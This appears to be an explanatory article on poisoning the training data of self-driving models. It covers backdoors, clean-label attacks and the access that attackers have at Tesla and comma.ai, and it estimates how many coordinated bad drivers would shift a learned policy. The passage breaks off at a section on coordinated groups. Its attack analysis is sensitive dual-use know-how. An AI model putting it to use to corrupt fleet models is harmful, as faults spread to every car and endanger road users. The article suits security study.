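# Poisoning of driving data used to train autonomous vehicles, and the risk to whole fleets

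## What does it mean to poison a fleet's training data?

Self-driving software learns much of its behaviour from recordings of people driving. Cameras and other sensors record the road while a computer logs how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. Engineers then train a neural network on many of these recordings until it drives in a similar way. The trained network, called a driving model, turns sensor data into a planned path or into steering and speed commands, or does one part of this job, such as forecasting where the car ahead will go. The developer installs the same model in every vehicle of a fleet.

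Data poisoning means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves worse, or behaves as an attacker wants. Suppose hundreds of drivers whose cars supply training data agree to drive wrongly in one kind of situation, for example by not giving way where a side road joins at a sharp angle, and to drive normally everywhere else. Their recordings would enter the training set with everybody else's. If the next model learned some of the habit, a software update would spread it to every car in the fleet. Whether this would work has to be tested, and researchers have mostly tested attackers with much better access to the data than these drivers have.

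### From a recording to a software update

Engineers call the development process a data closed loop. *An Overview about Emerging Technologies of Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes the loop as starting in the car, which records data and does a first screening. A server then searches the uploaded data for examples worth learning from. Software, human annotators or both then label what each recording contains, such as the outlines of other vehicles or the colour of a traffic light. Engineers use the labelled data to train a new model or to fine-tune (continue training) an existing one. They test the model and send it to the cars, usually as an over-the-air update like a phone's.

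*Data-Centric Evolution in Autonomous Driving* (2024) adds a smaller loop that begins after release. Large-scale simulation and road tests reveal situations that the model handles badly, and these are used in the next round of testing and updating. New data can therefore keep changing a fleet's model.

The selection step can help or hinder an attacker. Developers look for corner cases, the rare or odd situations that a model does not yet handle well. If the software selects a strange manoeuvre on an ordinary stretch of motorway at all, many normal examples will counteract it. In a rare situation, far fewer examples counteract it, and the software may keep it precisely because it is odd. That oddity could also draw a human reviewer's attention.

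### How a model learns from driving

*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Zou and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two designs. A modular system splits driving into parts such as object recognition, trajectory prediction, planning and control, with one or more models for each. An end-to-end system uses one model or group of models for most of the process of turning sensor data into a driving decision. Poisoned data can enter either system, but the two differ in where the "right answer" in each training example comes from, and so in who can tamper with it.

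In imitation learning the right answer is whatever the recorded driver did. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, treats driving as a long list of pairs, each a situation $s_i$ and the action $a_i$ that the driver took in it. If the action is a single number, such as a steering angle, training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make this quantity small:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\pi_\theta(s_i) - a_i\right)^2$$

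Here $\pi_\theta(s_i)$ is the action that the model produces in situation $s_i$, and $N$ is the number of examples. The formula doesn't measure whether $a_i$ was good driving, so an example from a driver who fails to give way gets the same weight as one from a careful driver. *Robust Maximum Entropy Behavior Cloning* (Hussein, Petrik and colleagues, 2021) points out that most imitation-learning methods assume that all demonstrations are trustworthy.

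An attacker can also exploit the way errors compound in behaviour cloning. A small error can take the car into a situation that the training data do not cover, where the model makes a larger error. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, note that one well-timed disturbance may be enough to start this, because unwanted acceleration is often harmless on a straight road but much less so in a sharp bend.

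Some developers use recordings less directly. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* (2025) describes a policy (a rule for choosing actions) trained in a simulator, where it can learn from the consequences of its own mistakes. But the simulator's images and correct actions both derive from real human driving, so the policy still depends on what people did.

Offline reinforcement learning also starts from a fixed set of recordings, with a reward attached to each action: a number for how well it turned out. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, write the aim as finding the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward,

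$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This ought to be a harder target for people who can only drive badly. If the developer computes the rewards honestly, dangerous driving earns a low one, and training steers the model away from it. Chen and colleagues' attacker changes the rewards as well as the actions.

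Trajectory prediction is the forecasting of other road users' movements. *Adversarial Backdoor Attack by Naturalistic Data Poisoning on Trajectory Prediction* (Pourkeshavarz, Sabokrou and Rasouli, 2023) describes the usual set-up, in which a model receives a vehicle's recent positions and a map of the lanes, and predicts the vehicle's positions over the next few moments. In training, the right answer comes from the recording, which shows where the vehicle went. The vehicle's driver therefore determined that answer, probably without knowing it.

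### Kinds of poisoning

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. The general idea has changed little since. *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) defines the poisoned training set as $D' = D \cup \Delta$, where $D$ is the original set and $\Delta$ holds the added, altered or mislabelled examples. The attacker can include at most $\epsilon$ such examples ($|\Delta| \leq \epsilon$), and chooses them to raise the trained model's error while keeping $D'$ close enough to $D$ to pass the developer's data checks. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has added or altered.

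Untargeted poisoning degrades a model's overall performance. It typically requires access to a broad portion of the data and is hard to hide. In *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024) think a model damaged this way is unlikely to reach production because its performance drops so visibly.

An attacker can also target a narrower set of cases. In what NIST calls subpopulation poisoning, the fault affects all examples that share certain features, and the attacker needs a number of poisoned examples proportional to the size of that group. The drivers at the angled junction are attempting something like this. They need to outweigh only a good part of the driving at such junctions, not all the driving in the dataset.

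A backdoor is a learned fault that stays dormant until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears. The trigger can be an image patch, an object at the roadside or a sequence of movements by nearby cars. A backdoor takes more work for the attacker, who has to plant the association during training and later present the trigger on the road. NIST describes backdoors as the only attacks that require control of both training and test data. The attacker gains concealment because, as Fernández Llorca and colleagues explain, a model with a backdoor does well on ordinary tests and the testers do not know what the trigger is.

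Only the junction itself triggers the junction fault, so any decent test of angled junctions should expose it if the developer runs one.

In a clean-label attack, every label or recorded action remains correct, so an inspector checking them would find no errors. In a simulated racing game, Kalra and colleagues pasted a small red square into some of the images in which the driver was accelerating and left the recorded actions unchanged. The policy trained on this data learned to associate the square with acceleration.

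Deliberate bad driving fits this definition awkwardly. The driver really did fail to give way, so the log is accurate and would pass a check for falsified entries. A reviewer who compared the action with the traffic rules could still object. That objection is much weaker for trajectory prediction, because a model that forecasts other people's movements has to learn from inconsiderate driving too.

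### Attacks on a finished model

Much of the better-known work on fooling self-driving cars involves altering what a finished model receives as input, not the data used to train it. Security researchers call this evasion. Fernández Llorca and colleagues give the example of graffiti that makes a recognition model mistake a stop sign for a yield sign.

Other vehicles can also mislead a self-driving car by the way they move. *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on autonomous vehicles' sensors, describes work by Zhang and colleagues in which an adversary drives a real car along a path designed to make the victim's software predict wrongly and make an unsafe decision. In *A Benchmark for Security Evaluation of Adversarial Manoeuvre Attacks in Autonomous Driving* (2026), Emamy, Maugeri and colleagues trained a simulated attacker limited to physically valid driving actions. On the highway, the attacker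 raised the victim's rate of failed missions by 10 percentage points. None of these attacks changes the model, so the victim drives as before once someone cleans the sign or the hostile car turns off.

A fault from poisoned data is stored in the model's weights, so every copy of the model carries it, and it can surface when the attacker is nowhere near. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues consider such faults harder to detect and reverse for this reason. But poisoning is also harder to carry out than evasion. Gupta and Passerone judge that evasion can require little more than a line of sight to the car, whereas poisoning generally requires privileged access to the data pipeline or long physical proximity to the hardware. An attacker has little reason to go to that trouble to harm one particular car, but poisoning is attractive because it can affect a whole fleet.

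An evasion attack can also poison training data. A hostile manoeuvre on the road is an evasion attack on the car that encounters it, but if that car uploads the recording, the manoeuvre may end up in the next training set.

### Who can change what

An attacker's options depend mostly on their access to the data. The attacker may be someone who contributes data, a road user recorded by other cars, an insider or annotator, or the operator of a car that sends model updates.

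Contributors supply training data from their own cars, phones or dashcams. They decide how they drive and, by choosing where and when to go, they also decide to some extent which situations they record. In behaviour cloning, their actions are themselves the training targets. They don't control other people's recordings, the annotators' labels or the selection rules. NIST considers poisoning difficult to mount in the real world because it requires control over the training process. Contributors have very little of that control, but they get it without breaking into anything. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (2025) points out that, with crowdsourced transport data in general, any user who has bad intentions or whose device has been hacked can send poisoned data to the server.

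An observed road user is a person or vehicle that somebody else's sensors record, and can change only what those sensors pick up. This still allows considerable influence over training data for trajectory prediction, because the observed vehicle's movement provides both the input and the right answer. In behaviour cloning, the model learns to copy the recording driver's actions, so the observed road user has to provoke one, for example by forcing that driver to brake.

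Few experiments give the attacker this little access. *Bait and Switch* (Patel, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2020) came close, with an attacker who changed only the street. In a driving simulator, electronic billboards next to traffic lights showed a different animal for each colour of the light while a car collected training data. The labels were correct and nobody edited the dataset. The retrained model learned to rely partly on the billboards, so it misread many of the lights when the attacker later swapped the animals.

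Insiders and annotators work on the dataset itself and, depending on their job, can change its labels, actions, rewards or images. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a malicious outside annotation service, and argue that this is realistic because driving developers routinely outsource annotation. The makers of two public driving datasets, nuScenes and PandaSet, credit Scale AI with labelling, and the makers of BDD100K, another public dataset, used Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Kalra and colleagues give their attacker complete access to the training data. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) gives its attacker somewhat less access. The attacker can slip a small share of doctored clips into the data a developer uses to fine-tune a video world model, a network that forecasts how the scene ahead will change, but cannot alter the recorded driving from which a second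 network learns to plan a path.

The last position exists only under federated learning, in which each car trains the model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a server. Someone who controls such a car can send any update they like, without having to drive badly. NIST classes this as model poisoning, and *Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) is one study of it in driving.

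Most published experiments on driving models give the attacker the access of an insider or of a car that sends updates. The plan at the angled junction needs only contributors, or perhaps observed road users. This difference is easy to overlook because some of the insider attacks use other cars' movements as the trigger. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the victim swerves left when two cars overtake it at the same time. Real drivers could perform that manoeuvre to set off the backdoor, but to plant it, the researchers overwrote the victim's actions and rewards in the training data. Pourkeshavarz and colleagues also made changes that nobody could make just by driving. They altered a vehicle's recorded positions, gave it a malicious future path, and bent the lanes on the map so that this path looked natural.

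The success rates in such studies therefore do not apply directly to a crowd of badly behaved drivers. The studies show that driving models learn false associations when someone plants them precisely, but people on a road lack that precision. *SoK* identifies precision as the key challenge even for an attacker who has to reproduce a computed path with a real car at test time. Drivers trying to teach a model a pattern would have to get it roughly right many times.

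## Whose driving do self-driving cars learn from?

The plan at the angled junction can only work if ordinary owners can get their driving into a training set. Some can, because Tesla and comma.ai both train their self-driving software on recordings from customers' cars. Comma.ai makes openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that people add to cars they already own. Waymo runs its own robotaxis, so its customers have no driving to contribute. But any car that records its trips also films the traffic around it, and researchers have found several ways to learn from those drivers too.

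### What Tesla takes from customers' cars

Tesla's self-driving software goes to 1.3 million vehicles, according to *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (Elluswamy, 2026). Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, describes the software as one large end-to-end network that takes in camera video, the car's motion and its route, and produces the next steering and acceleration command. When a customer drives by hand, their steering and acceleration can therefore serve as the training target. Their driving can also influence cars far away. Elluswamy said that Tesla had no data from China when it first shipped the software there, so cars in China relied on what the model had learned elsewhere.

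Under Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, owners must opt in before their cars share camera recordings meant for training, which Tesla calls Fleet Learning recordings. Owners control this consent through a touchscreen menu. The recordings last at most 30 seconds, and Tesla promises not to link them to the owner or the car. According to Tesla's *Data Provision Disclosure*, cars collect them only in limited scenarios. Cars can also share Safety Event recordings after a serious event such as a collision, and Tesla links those to the vehicle's identification number.

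In *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, Elluswamy (2025) showed a research workshop clips of people driving manually through rare situations and called such data very useful for training. An owner who read only Tesla's privacy notice might conclude that the company had no interest in how they drive, because the notice gives the purpose of Fleet Learning as recognising things like lane lines, street signs and traffic lights.

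Tesla can't store everything its cars capture. Elluswamy described reducing 500 years of driving to an essential set that still covers the full range of situations. Explicit triggers select some clips, and small neural networks that detect particular scenarios select others. Tesla also finds clips by constantly comparing the model's predictions with what happened.

A Tesla patent shows how the small networks could work. Karpathy (2025), in *System and Method for Obtaining Training Data*, starts from a situation that the current model handles badly, such as the exit of a tunnel. Engineers collect perhaps a hundred or a thousand examples and train a small classifier to recognise the situation. They send the classifier to cars over the air without touching the main driving software. In each car it reads $h_k(x)$, which is what layer $k$ of the existing network computes from the sensor data $x$,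 and turns this into a score. The car keeps the data for upload if

$$g(h_k(x)) > \tau,$$

where $g$ is the classifier and $\tau$ a threshold.

Engineers can add further conditions, such as the car's location or whether the driver has recently disengaged a self-driving feature. They can also limit collection to, say, once every 30 minutes. The upload may include speed, steering and braking, and people may review and annotate it before it goes into training. The patent application dates from 2019 and describes what Tesla might do, so the company's current system may differ in the details, but the general idea matches Elluswamy's account.

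The comparison with the model's prediction probably matters most for a group of deviating drivers. The Drive describes Tesla's version, called shadow mode. While a person drives, the software works out what it would have done, and the car takes a snapshot when the two differ. Someone who deliberately fails to give way will differ from any competent model, so if the trigger works as described, it should pick out their driving from many ordinary trips. A classifier that looked for angled junctions would collect both careful and careless driving there.

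An uploaded clip isn't necessarily used for training, though. Greenspun (2023) quotes Walter Isaacson's biography of Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on the company's learned planner. By early 2023 the planner project had analysed 10 million frames of video from customers' cars. Human labellers, many in Buffalo, New York, graded the videos. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do", and the team trained only on the videos that met this standard. The network didn't work well until it had been trained on at least a million clips.

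This selection applies to clips, not people, so a bad driver's good moments can get in and a good driver's lapses should be left out. An attacker who drives well almost everywhere earns no extra trust by doing so, but also loses none when a grader rejects a clip. Tesla's staff know that some people drive badly on purpose. Elluswamy said in 2026 that the most dangerous drivers do horrible things for no good reason, "maybe for fun".

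Some contributors have had more influence than others. Electrek (2024) summarised Business Insider's interviews with more than a dozen current and former Tesla employees. According to these interviews, staff meticulously scrutinised clips from Musk's own cars and gave "VIP" treatment to data from YouTubers and other high-profile drivers. The software may therefore drive better on those people's routes.

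This is hard to reconcile with fully anonymous recordings. The National (2023) reported that a former employee also described a tool that let labellers see on Google Maps where a recording came from. The Drive found that a car's random ID number could persist for weeks, long enough in theory for someone to link its uploads. Tesla may have tightened its privacy practices since. If it now keeps clips as anonymous as it promises in its notice, it loses an easy way to check whether a series of strange clips came from the same few cars.

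Contributors also learn little about which of their clips are used. Owners consent to sharing in general, not clip by clip. Since Tesla promises not to link a Fleet Learning clip to its car, the company would struggle to tell an owner who asked which clips it had kept. A group of deviating drivers would therefore have to repeat their manoeuvre without knowing whether Tesla had kept any recording of it.

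### The rolling stop

A driving model can learn people's ordinary habits without anybody meaning harm. Tesla's trouble with stop signs is a good example, but it is easy to misread because it began with a behavior that engineers had programmed on purpose.

In October 2020 Tesla sent an update to the limited group of customers testing its Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta software. The update allowed a "rolling stop", in which the car went through an all-way-stop junction without stopping completely. Tesla later listed the conditions in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which it filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The owner had to have enabled the function, and the car had to be approaching the all-way stop at less than 5.6 mph with sufficient visibility. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the junction, and every road into the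 junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition was not met, the car stopped completely.

The Drive reported that customers could see a notice in the settings for both the "Average" and "Assertive" driving profiles that the car might perform rolling stops. Tesla met the regulator twice in January 2022 and decided on January 20 to recall the software. The remedy for the 53,822 recalled vehicles was another over-the-air update that switched the function off. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries connected with the function. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022), Musk said "there were no safety issues" and that the car had simply slowed to about 2 mph and continued if the view was clear.

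Engineers specified this rule, with its 5.6 mph limit and list of conditions, and the cars did not learn it from bad drivers. The recall is evidence that one software decision can reach tens of thousands of cars and that an update can reverse it, but not that the training data was contaminated.

A year later, Fortune (2023) reported a recall of all 362,758 vehicles with FSD Beta over several unsafe actions, including failing to stop completely at stop signs. Tesla carried out the recall but disagreed with the regulator's analysis. The reason the cars were still failing to stop is less clear than in the first recall, so it would be a mistake to blame human training data.

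Musk showed the learned version, a new release called FSD V12, in a livestreamed drive through Palo Alto in August 2023. *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* (Kothari, 2023) reports his explanation that it had no line of code for stopping at stop signs and had learned from videos of people driving Teslas. At one junction the car slowed at the stop sign but rolled over the painted marker without stopping. Elluswamy, who was in the car, said that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk added that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted.

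The 0.5% figure comes from a remark made during a drive, and reports differ on what it measures. In Kothari's version, it is the share of people who stop at stop signs. Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo* reports that Musk said 5% and his colleague corrected him, saying that 0.5% of drivers come to a complete standstill at every stop sign. That is much less dramatic, since it excludes even a driver who rolls through one sign in fifty. If Kothari's version is right, 10,000 recorded arrivals at stop signs would include about 50 full stops, and a model trained to copy those recordings would be rewarded for creeping through and learn to do it.

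Tesla's graders were already looking for five-star driving by early 2023, but this filter may not have excluded drivers who roll through empty junctions, since a considerate, smooth driver can do that without bothering a passenger. Tesla's idea of good driving has also not always matched the traffic rules. According to CarExpert, a worker told Business Insider that staff were sometimes told to ignore "No Turn on Red" and "No U-Turn" signs.

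Tesla also wants its cars to break some rules. In both of his talks, Elluswamy showed a car crossing into the oncoming lane to get round a large puddle, and defended this as the right decision because the car could see that nobody was coming. If Tesla threw out every clip of a driver crossing the line, it would lose examples of the judgement it hopes to teach. But if it keeps them, a simple check against the traffic code might not distinguish a malicious clip from these exceptions.

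Musk's remark about artificial training also shows that a developer can override what nearly all its contributors do. Engineers could, for instance, give full stops more weight or add more examples of them, though neither report explains which method Tesla chose. They had to know about the habit to correct it, and Tesla had already recalled its software over rolling stops. A habit that appears only at one unusual type of junction would be easier to overlook.

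### openpilot and other sources of customer data

comma.ai's default is the reverse of Tesla's. openpilot uploads driving data unless the user turns this off, and the company uses the data to train better models. The logs cover the road-facing cameras, satellite position, motion sensors and the messages on the car's internal network. Users can look at their own drives through an online service, so they can see more of what they have contributed than a Tesla owner can. That still doesn't tell them which drives ended up in training.

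The company started with few drivers. Fortune (2017) reported that 73 people were driving with openpilot and more than 1,000 used Chffr, the company's dashcam app for phones. Together they had supplied over a million miles of driving, which engineers used to train models of driving behaviour. One person who consistently drove in an unusual way could make up a noticeable part of a dataset with a thousand contributors. The same person would contribute a tiny share of Tesla's data, except in situations that hardly anyone else records. A phone on the windscreen also records less than a connected car. It doesn't measure the pedals, so the developer may have to infer the driver's actions from how the scene moves.

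How much a driver's data can teach a model also depends on what the model controls. *Learning to Drive from a World Model* describes a policy that comma.ai trained in a simulator built from human driving. The policy controls only steering, and the paper leaves acceleration and braking for future work. Drivers who didn't give way could hardly have taught it to do the same, because yielding is mostly done by slowing down. Drivers who cut corners when turning would have been a more relevant concern.

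Some contributors don't run comma.ai's own version of openpilot. Users of sunnypilot, a modified version, can choose to upload drives directly to comma.ai's servers, according to sunnypilot's *Privacy Policy*. Those drives may or may not be used for training. But because openpilot is open source and anyone can change it, comma.ai has less reason than Tesla to assume that a log came from unaltered software.

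Other carmakers have similar ambitions. Rivian, for instance, has presented plans to train large driving models on data from its fleet. Carmakers' privacy policies are a poor guide to what happens in practice. Moore, Yamagishi and colleagues studied the US policies of 17 major manufacturers in *What Are Cars Collecting?* and found that disclosures about sensitive data were often vague or inconsistent.

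Where information is missing, security researchers have sometimes made generous assumptions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write in *Towards Backdoor Attacks against LiDAR Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* that developers commonly collect data from self-driving car users, who usually annotate it themselves by marking the position and size of each object. (Lidar measures distances with laser pulses.) A contributor who writes the labels could delete a car from them, which isn't possible through driving alone.

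Tesla's process looked different even in 2021. CleanTechnica (2021) described clips of 45 seconds to a minute from customers' cars and the company's own engineering cars. Tesla's servers ran neural networks over each clip, and an algorithm then produced the final labels. Car owners had no part in the labelling. Attacking such a system with false labels requires an insider, or an annotator if people correct the software's output.

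### Employed drivers, ride-hailing and maps

Tesla also records with cars that it owns. Its *Fleet Validation Vehicle Privacy Notice* (2023) describes clearly marked cars that gather road data for research, testing and development. Its robotaxis can also send Fleet Learning recordings, according to Tesla's *Robotaxi Rider Privacy Notice*. When nobody sits at the wheel of a robotaxi, the model steers, so the only human drivers recorded are those in other vehicles.

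Wayve, a British developer, trains a single network on examples of driving. Within a year, the company went from driving mainly in London to operating across 500 cities (ZenML, 2025). If a developer gets its examples from paid drivers, an outsider would have to take a job there to contribute any. The developer would also know who drove which car and when, making it far easier to remove one person's driving later. But with a few hundred paid drivers, each one supplies a larger share of the data than a Tesla customer does.

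Ride-hailing companies can collect data for others, as Uber does for partner companies that are developing autonomous vehicles. Uber says that its vehicles record radar, lidar and camera data, along with location and time, and that it uses the recordings to understand driving patterns and support self-driving models. It also says that neither it nor its partners use the data to identify, track or profile individuals. That is good for privacy, but it means that other motorists would appear in the data as anonymous moving objects, and nothing would show whether the same person appears repeatedly. If Uber's partners train models to copy the drivers of the recording vehicles, those drivers are contributors as well.

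Less obviously, driving habits can also reach a self-driving system through its maps. Developers use high-definition (HD) maps, which record details such as lanes far more precisely than a navigation app does. Consumer Reports found that two companies that make these maps, Mobileye and Carmera, were promoting them to city planners, partly as a way to see where drivers tend to speed. The data behind such a map can therefore describe how people drive on a road as well as the road itself. If a self-driving system took its usual speed for a bend from such a map, the habits of local drivers would influence it even though no network had copied them.

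### Learning from everyone else on the road

Observed road users don't consent, and they can't opt out. Their movements matter most for trajectory prediction, where the model is trained to predict the path a vehicle actually took. Vanhoucke's slides on research at Waymo include MotionLM, a forecasting model that treats a path through traffic as a sentence and short movements as its words. It treats the interaction between road users as something like a conversation, and learns which movement is likely to come next. According to the same slides, once the architecture is good, performance keeps improving with more data. Developers therefore have a reason to learn from as many passing vehicles as they can.

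Simulators also use recorded traffic. *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning for Driving Simulation* (2018) used recordings of two US highways, 45 minutes for each, to train a model to imitate the drivers on them. The simulator placed vehicles where real ones had been and replayed their movements, except for some vehicles that the model controlled. The model chose an acceleration and a rate of turn for each of its vehicles ten times a second, for 20 seconds at a time.

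Developers may want bad driving in the data they use for simulation. Latent Logic, a company that grew out of Oxford University, learned how road users behave from traffic-camera and drone footage. Its co-founder Shimon Whiteson said the aim was realistic behaviour, including bad driving, rather than perfect behaviour. Tesla's world simulator is a neural network that generates the next camera images from past images and a chosen action. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy said in 2025 that any kind of driving is good enough to train it, since it has to reproduce unusual situations too. In 2026 he said the driving model and the simulator can learn from the same dataset.

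A clip of bad driving can therefore be useful for training the simulator, even if a driving model shouldn't imitate it. People who drive badly can't change the physics of a skid, but they can affect how simulated traffic responds. That can distort what a driving model learns in the simulator, even if the model never copies a recorded driver. If enough recorded drivers brake whenever someone pushes in, a model that practises among simulated versions of them could learn that pushing in works. If the recorded drivers are aggressive instead, the model might learn to be more careful than it needs to be.

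A few research systems also learn to drive from the vehicles around the recording car. In *Learning from All Vehicles*, Chen and Krähenbühl (2022) argue that a recording car rarely has a near-accident itself but often records other drivers having one. Training on those drivers' behavior gives the model more examples of these rare situations without extra data collection.

Other vehicles don't share their sensor data or their drivers' intentions, so the system has to reconstruct both. It first turns the recording car's camera and lidar data into a map-like view of the scene, which it can centre on any vehicle. A planner $M$ then predicts a series of future positions from the scene features $f$ around a vehicle and a command $c$, such as "turn left". For the recording car the command is known. For every other vehicle, training tries all the commands and keeps the one whose predicted path comes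 closest to the path $y$ that the vehicle took:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{own}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y - M(f,c)\rVert_1\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{other}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{c}\lVert y - M(f,c)\rVert_1\right]$$

Training minimises the average error on the recording car's own driving plus $\lambda$ times the average error on strangers' driving. The weight $\lambda$ starts near zero and grows as $1 - 0.8^{n/4000}$, where $n$ is the number of training steps. It reaches 0.2 after 4,000 steps and about 0.9 after 40,000. By the end, the error on strangers' driving counts almost as much as the error on the recording car's own.

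In the CARLA driving simulator, the finished system scored 61.85 on a public leaderboard's measure of driving quality, 25 points above the previous best method, so strangers' driving was evidently useful. But Chen and Krähenbühl trained two parts of the system only on the recording car's driving. One is a second network that refines the planned path, which needs the car's intended route, and that is known only for the recording car. The other decides when to brake for traffic lights and hazards, and it learns from when the recording car braked. A stranger who ran a red light in front of the recording car could therefore influence the planned path, but not that braking decision.

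*Learning by Watching* (2021) also trains a model on other vehicles' driving, by reconstructing what was visible from them and inferring their drivers' actions. Its model completed 92% of the tasks on an older CARLA test with 30 minutes of driving data, and 82% with 10 minutes. Needing so little data is attractive to developers, but a small dataset contains few good examples to counteract a bad one.

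Henaff, Canziani and LeCun (2019), in *Model-Predictive Policy Learning with Uncertainty Regularization for Driving in Dense Traffic*, trained a driving policy on traffic-camera recordings instead of data from a recording car. They penalised the policy for straying into situations where its forecasts were uncertain. In a system like this, any motorist who passes the camera could influence what the policy learns. These research results don't establish that any company's cars on the road learn from strangers in this way.

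Developers are also starting to train on video that doesn't come from a fleet. In *HelloWorld* (2026), a driving world model, recordings from seven-camera cars made up 35.1% of the training windows in the first stage, and general-purpose video made up the rest. A caption check had reduced the fleet video from about 1.51 million windows to 1.28 million. Such a check tests whether the caption matches the video, so it would not remove a correctly described clip of terrible driving. If some of the general-purpose video comes from the open web, anyone who can post a video could contribute training data without owning a car.

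### Sources of driving data and attacker positions

Nobody in the table below can send model updates directly, since that requires federated learning.

| Source | Attacker position | What the person controls | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla customers' cars | Contributor | Their driving and whether to share data, but not which clips Tesla keeps | Tesla on consent; Elluswamy on selection |
| Cars with openpilot | Contributor | Their driving, whether to upload it and possibly the software that logs it | Uploads documented; altered logs an inference |
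| Phone dashcam app | Contributor | Where and how they drive | Fortune, for comma.ai in 2017 |
| Developer's own cars with employed drivers | Insider | Their driving, under an employer who can trace it | Tesla's cars documented; traceability an inference |
| Grading and labelling | Insider or annotator | Which clips count as good driving, or what the labels contain | Greenspun, for Tesla in early 2023 |
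| Traffic around customers' cars and robotaxis | Observed road user | Only their own movements | Recording documented; effect on Tesla's model an inference |
| Uber's recording vehicles | Observed road user, and possibly the vehicle's driver | Their own movements | Uber on the sensors; the driver's role an inference |
| Roadside cameras | Observed road user | Only their own movements | Henaff and colleagues, in research |
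| General-purpose video | Contributor, if the video comes from the web | What the video shows | *HelloWorld* on the use of such video; web origin an inference |
| Maps built from car data | Contributor | The speeds and paths that the map records | Consumer Reports on the content; effect on driving an inference |

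## How many drivers would it take to change what a model learns?

Nobody appears to have measured how many drivers it would take on a real fleet, but theory and smaller experiments narrow the answer considerably. A thousand drivers could supply most of the data from one unusual type of junction while making no difference at ordinary stop signs. Their effect on the model would then depend on how it handles contradictory examples and which clips the developer keeps.

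### When drivers disagree

In an invented example, many recordings show cars reaching the same stop line in the same conditions, and a model has to learn how fast to cross it. Most drivers stop, which counts as a speed of 0, but a share $a$ of all drivers pass the line at 5 m/s (about 11 mph). Nothing in the camera images predicts who will stop, so the model has to learn one response for every arrival.

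If training minimises the squared error, as in simple behaviour cloning, the best speed $v$ is the one that makes

$$(1-a)\,v^2 + a\,(v-5)^2$$

as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives $v = 5a$, the average of what the drivers did. When 10% of them pass the line, the model creeps over it at 0.5 m/s, although no driver in the recordings did that. Every extra deviating driver moves the model, but only slightly.

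Other learners pick the most common action. They stop when $a$ is below one half and drive at 5 m/s when it is above. Training on absolute error, which Chen and Krähenbühl used for their planner, has the same threshold in this example because the median speed minimizes that error.

A model can also learn how often drivers take each action and pick one at random in those proportions. It then repeats the fault with probability $a$, at the full 5 m/s. Forecasting models such as Waymo's MotionLM can behave like this.

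| Share of drivers who pass the line | Squared error | Commonest action | Sampling from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05 m/s | Stops | Passes 1 time in 100 |
| 10% | 0.5 m/s | Stops | Passes 1 time in 10 |
| 40% | 2 m/s | Stops | Passes 2 times in 5 |
| 60% | 3 m/s | Passes at 5 m/s | Passes 3 times in 5 |

The sampling model would be the hardest to test. At a 1% share, a tester who drove up to the line ten times would have about a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. A fleet that reached such lines 10,000 times a day would run through them about 100 times a day.

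The example's main simplification is that all the arrivals look alike. If the group misbehaves only where a side road joins at a sharp angle, the model can learn a separate response for those junctions. In that case, $a$ is the share of bad examples among the recordings of angled junctions. This local share can be far higher than the poisoning rate, which is the share of bad examples in the whole dataset. Even in Kalra and colleagues' racing game, where the attacked action was common, poisoning 5% of the acceleration examples meant altering only 2.31% of the data.

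### How a small error grows

A car that creeps over the line at 0.5 m/s may become a bigger problem, because errors compound in behaviour cloning. Theorists have worked out how quickly they can build up.

Suppose a model makes a mistake with probability $q$ at each step and never recovers from the first one. Over $H$ steps, it spends roughly $qH^2/2$ of them off course. With ten decisions a second for 20 seconds and $q = 0.001$, it is off course for nearly 20 of 200 steps. If the car recovered immediately from every mistake, the figure would be 0.2. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without extra assumptions, no algorithm can beat this quadratic growth in the worst case.

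The worst case is even worse for continuous quantities such as steering and speed. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even if the system being controlled is stable. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), which summarises this line of work, changing the learning procedure cannot rule out exponential growth, but errors appear less severe when the model chooses from a fixed list of actions.

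*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* finds that demonstrations with good coverage avoid the build-up of errors. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) mentions adding noise while people record demonstrations, so that the data include their corrections. It also discusses methods in which an expert shows what to do in situations the model itself has reached. A developer that trains in a simulator, as comma.ai does, gives its model similar practice at recovering from errors.

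A few drivers' slight influence on the model could therefore compound into a dangerous manoeuvre, but they would have little control over which one.

### What a coordinated group can do
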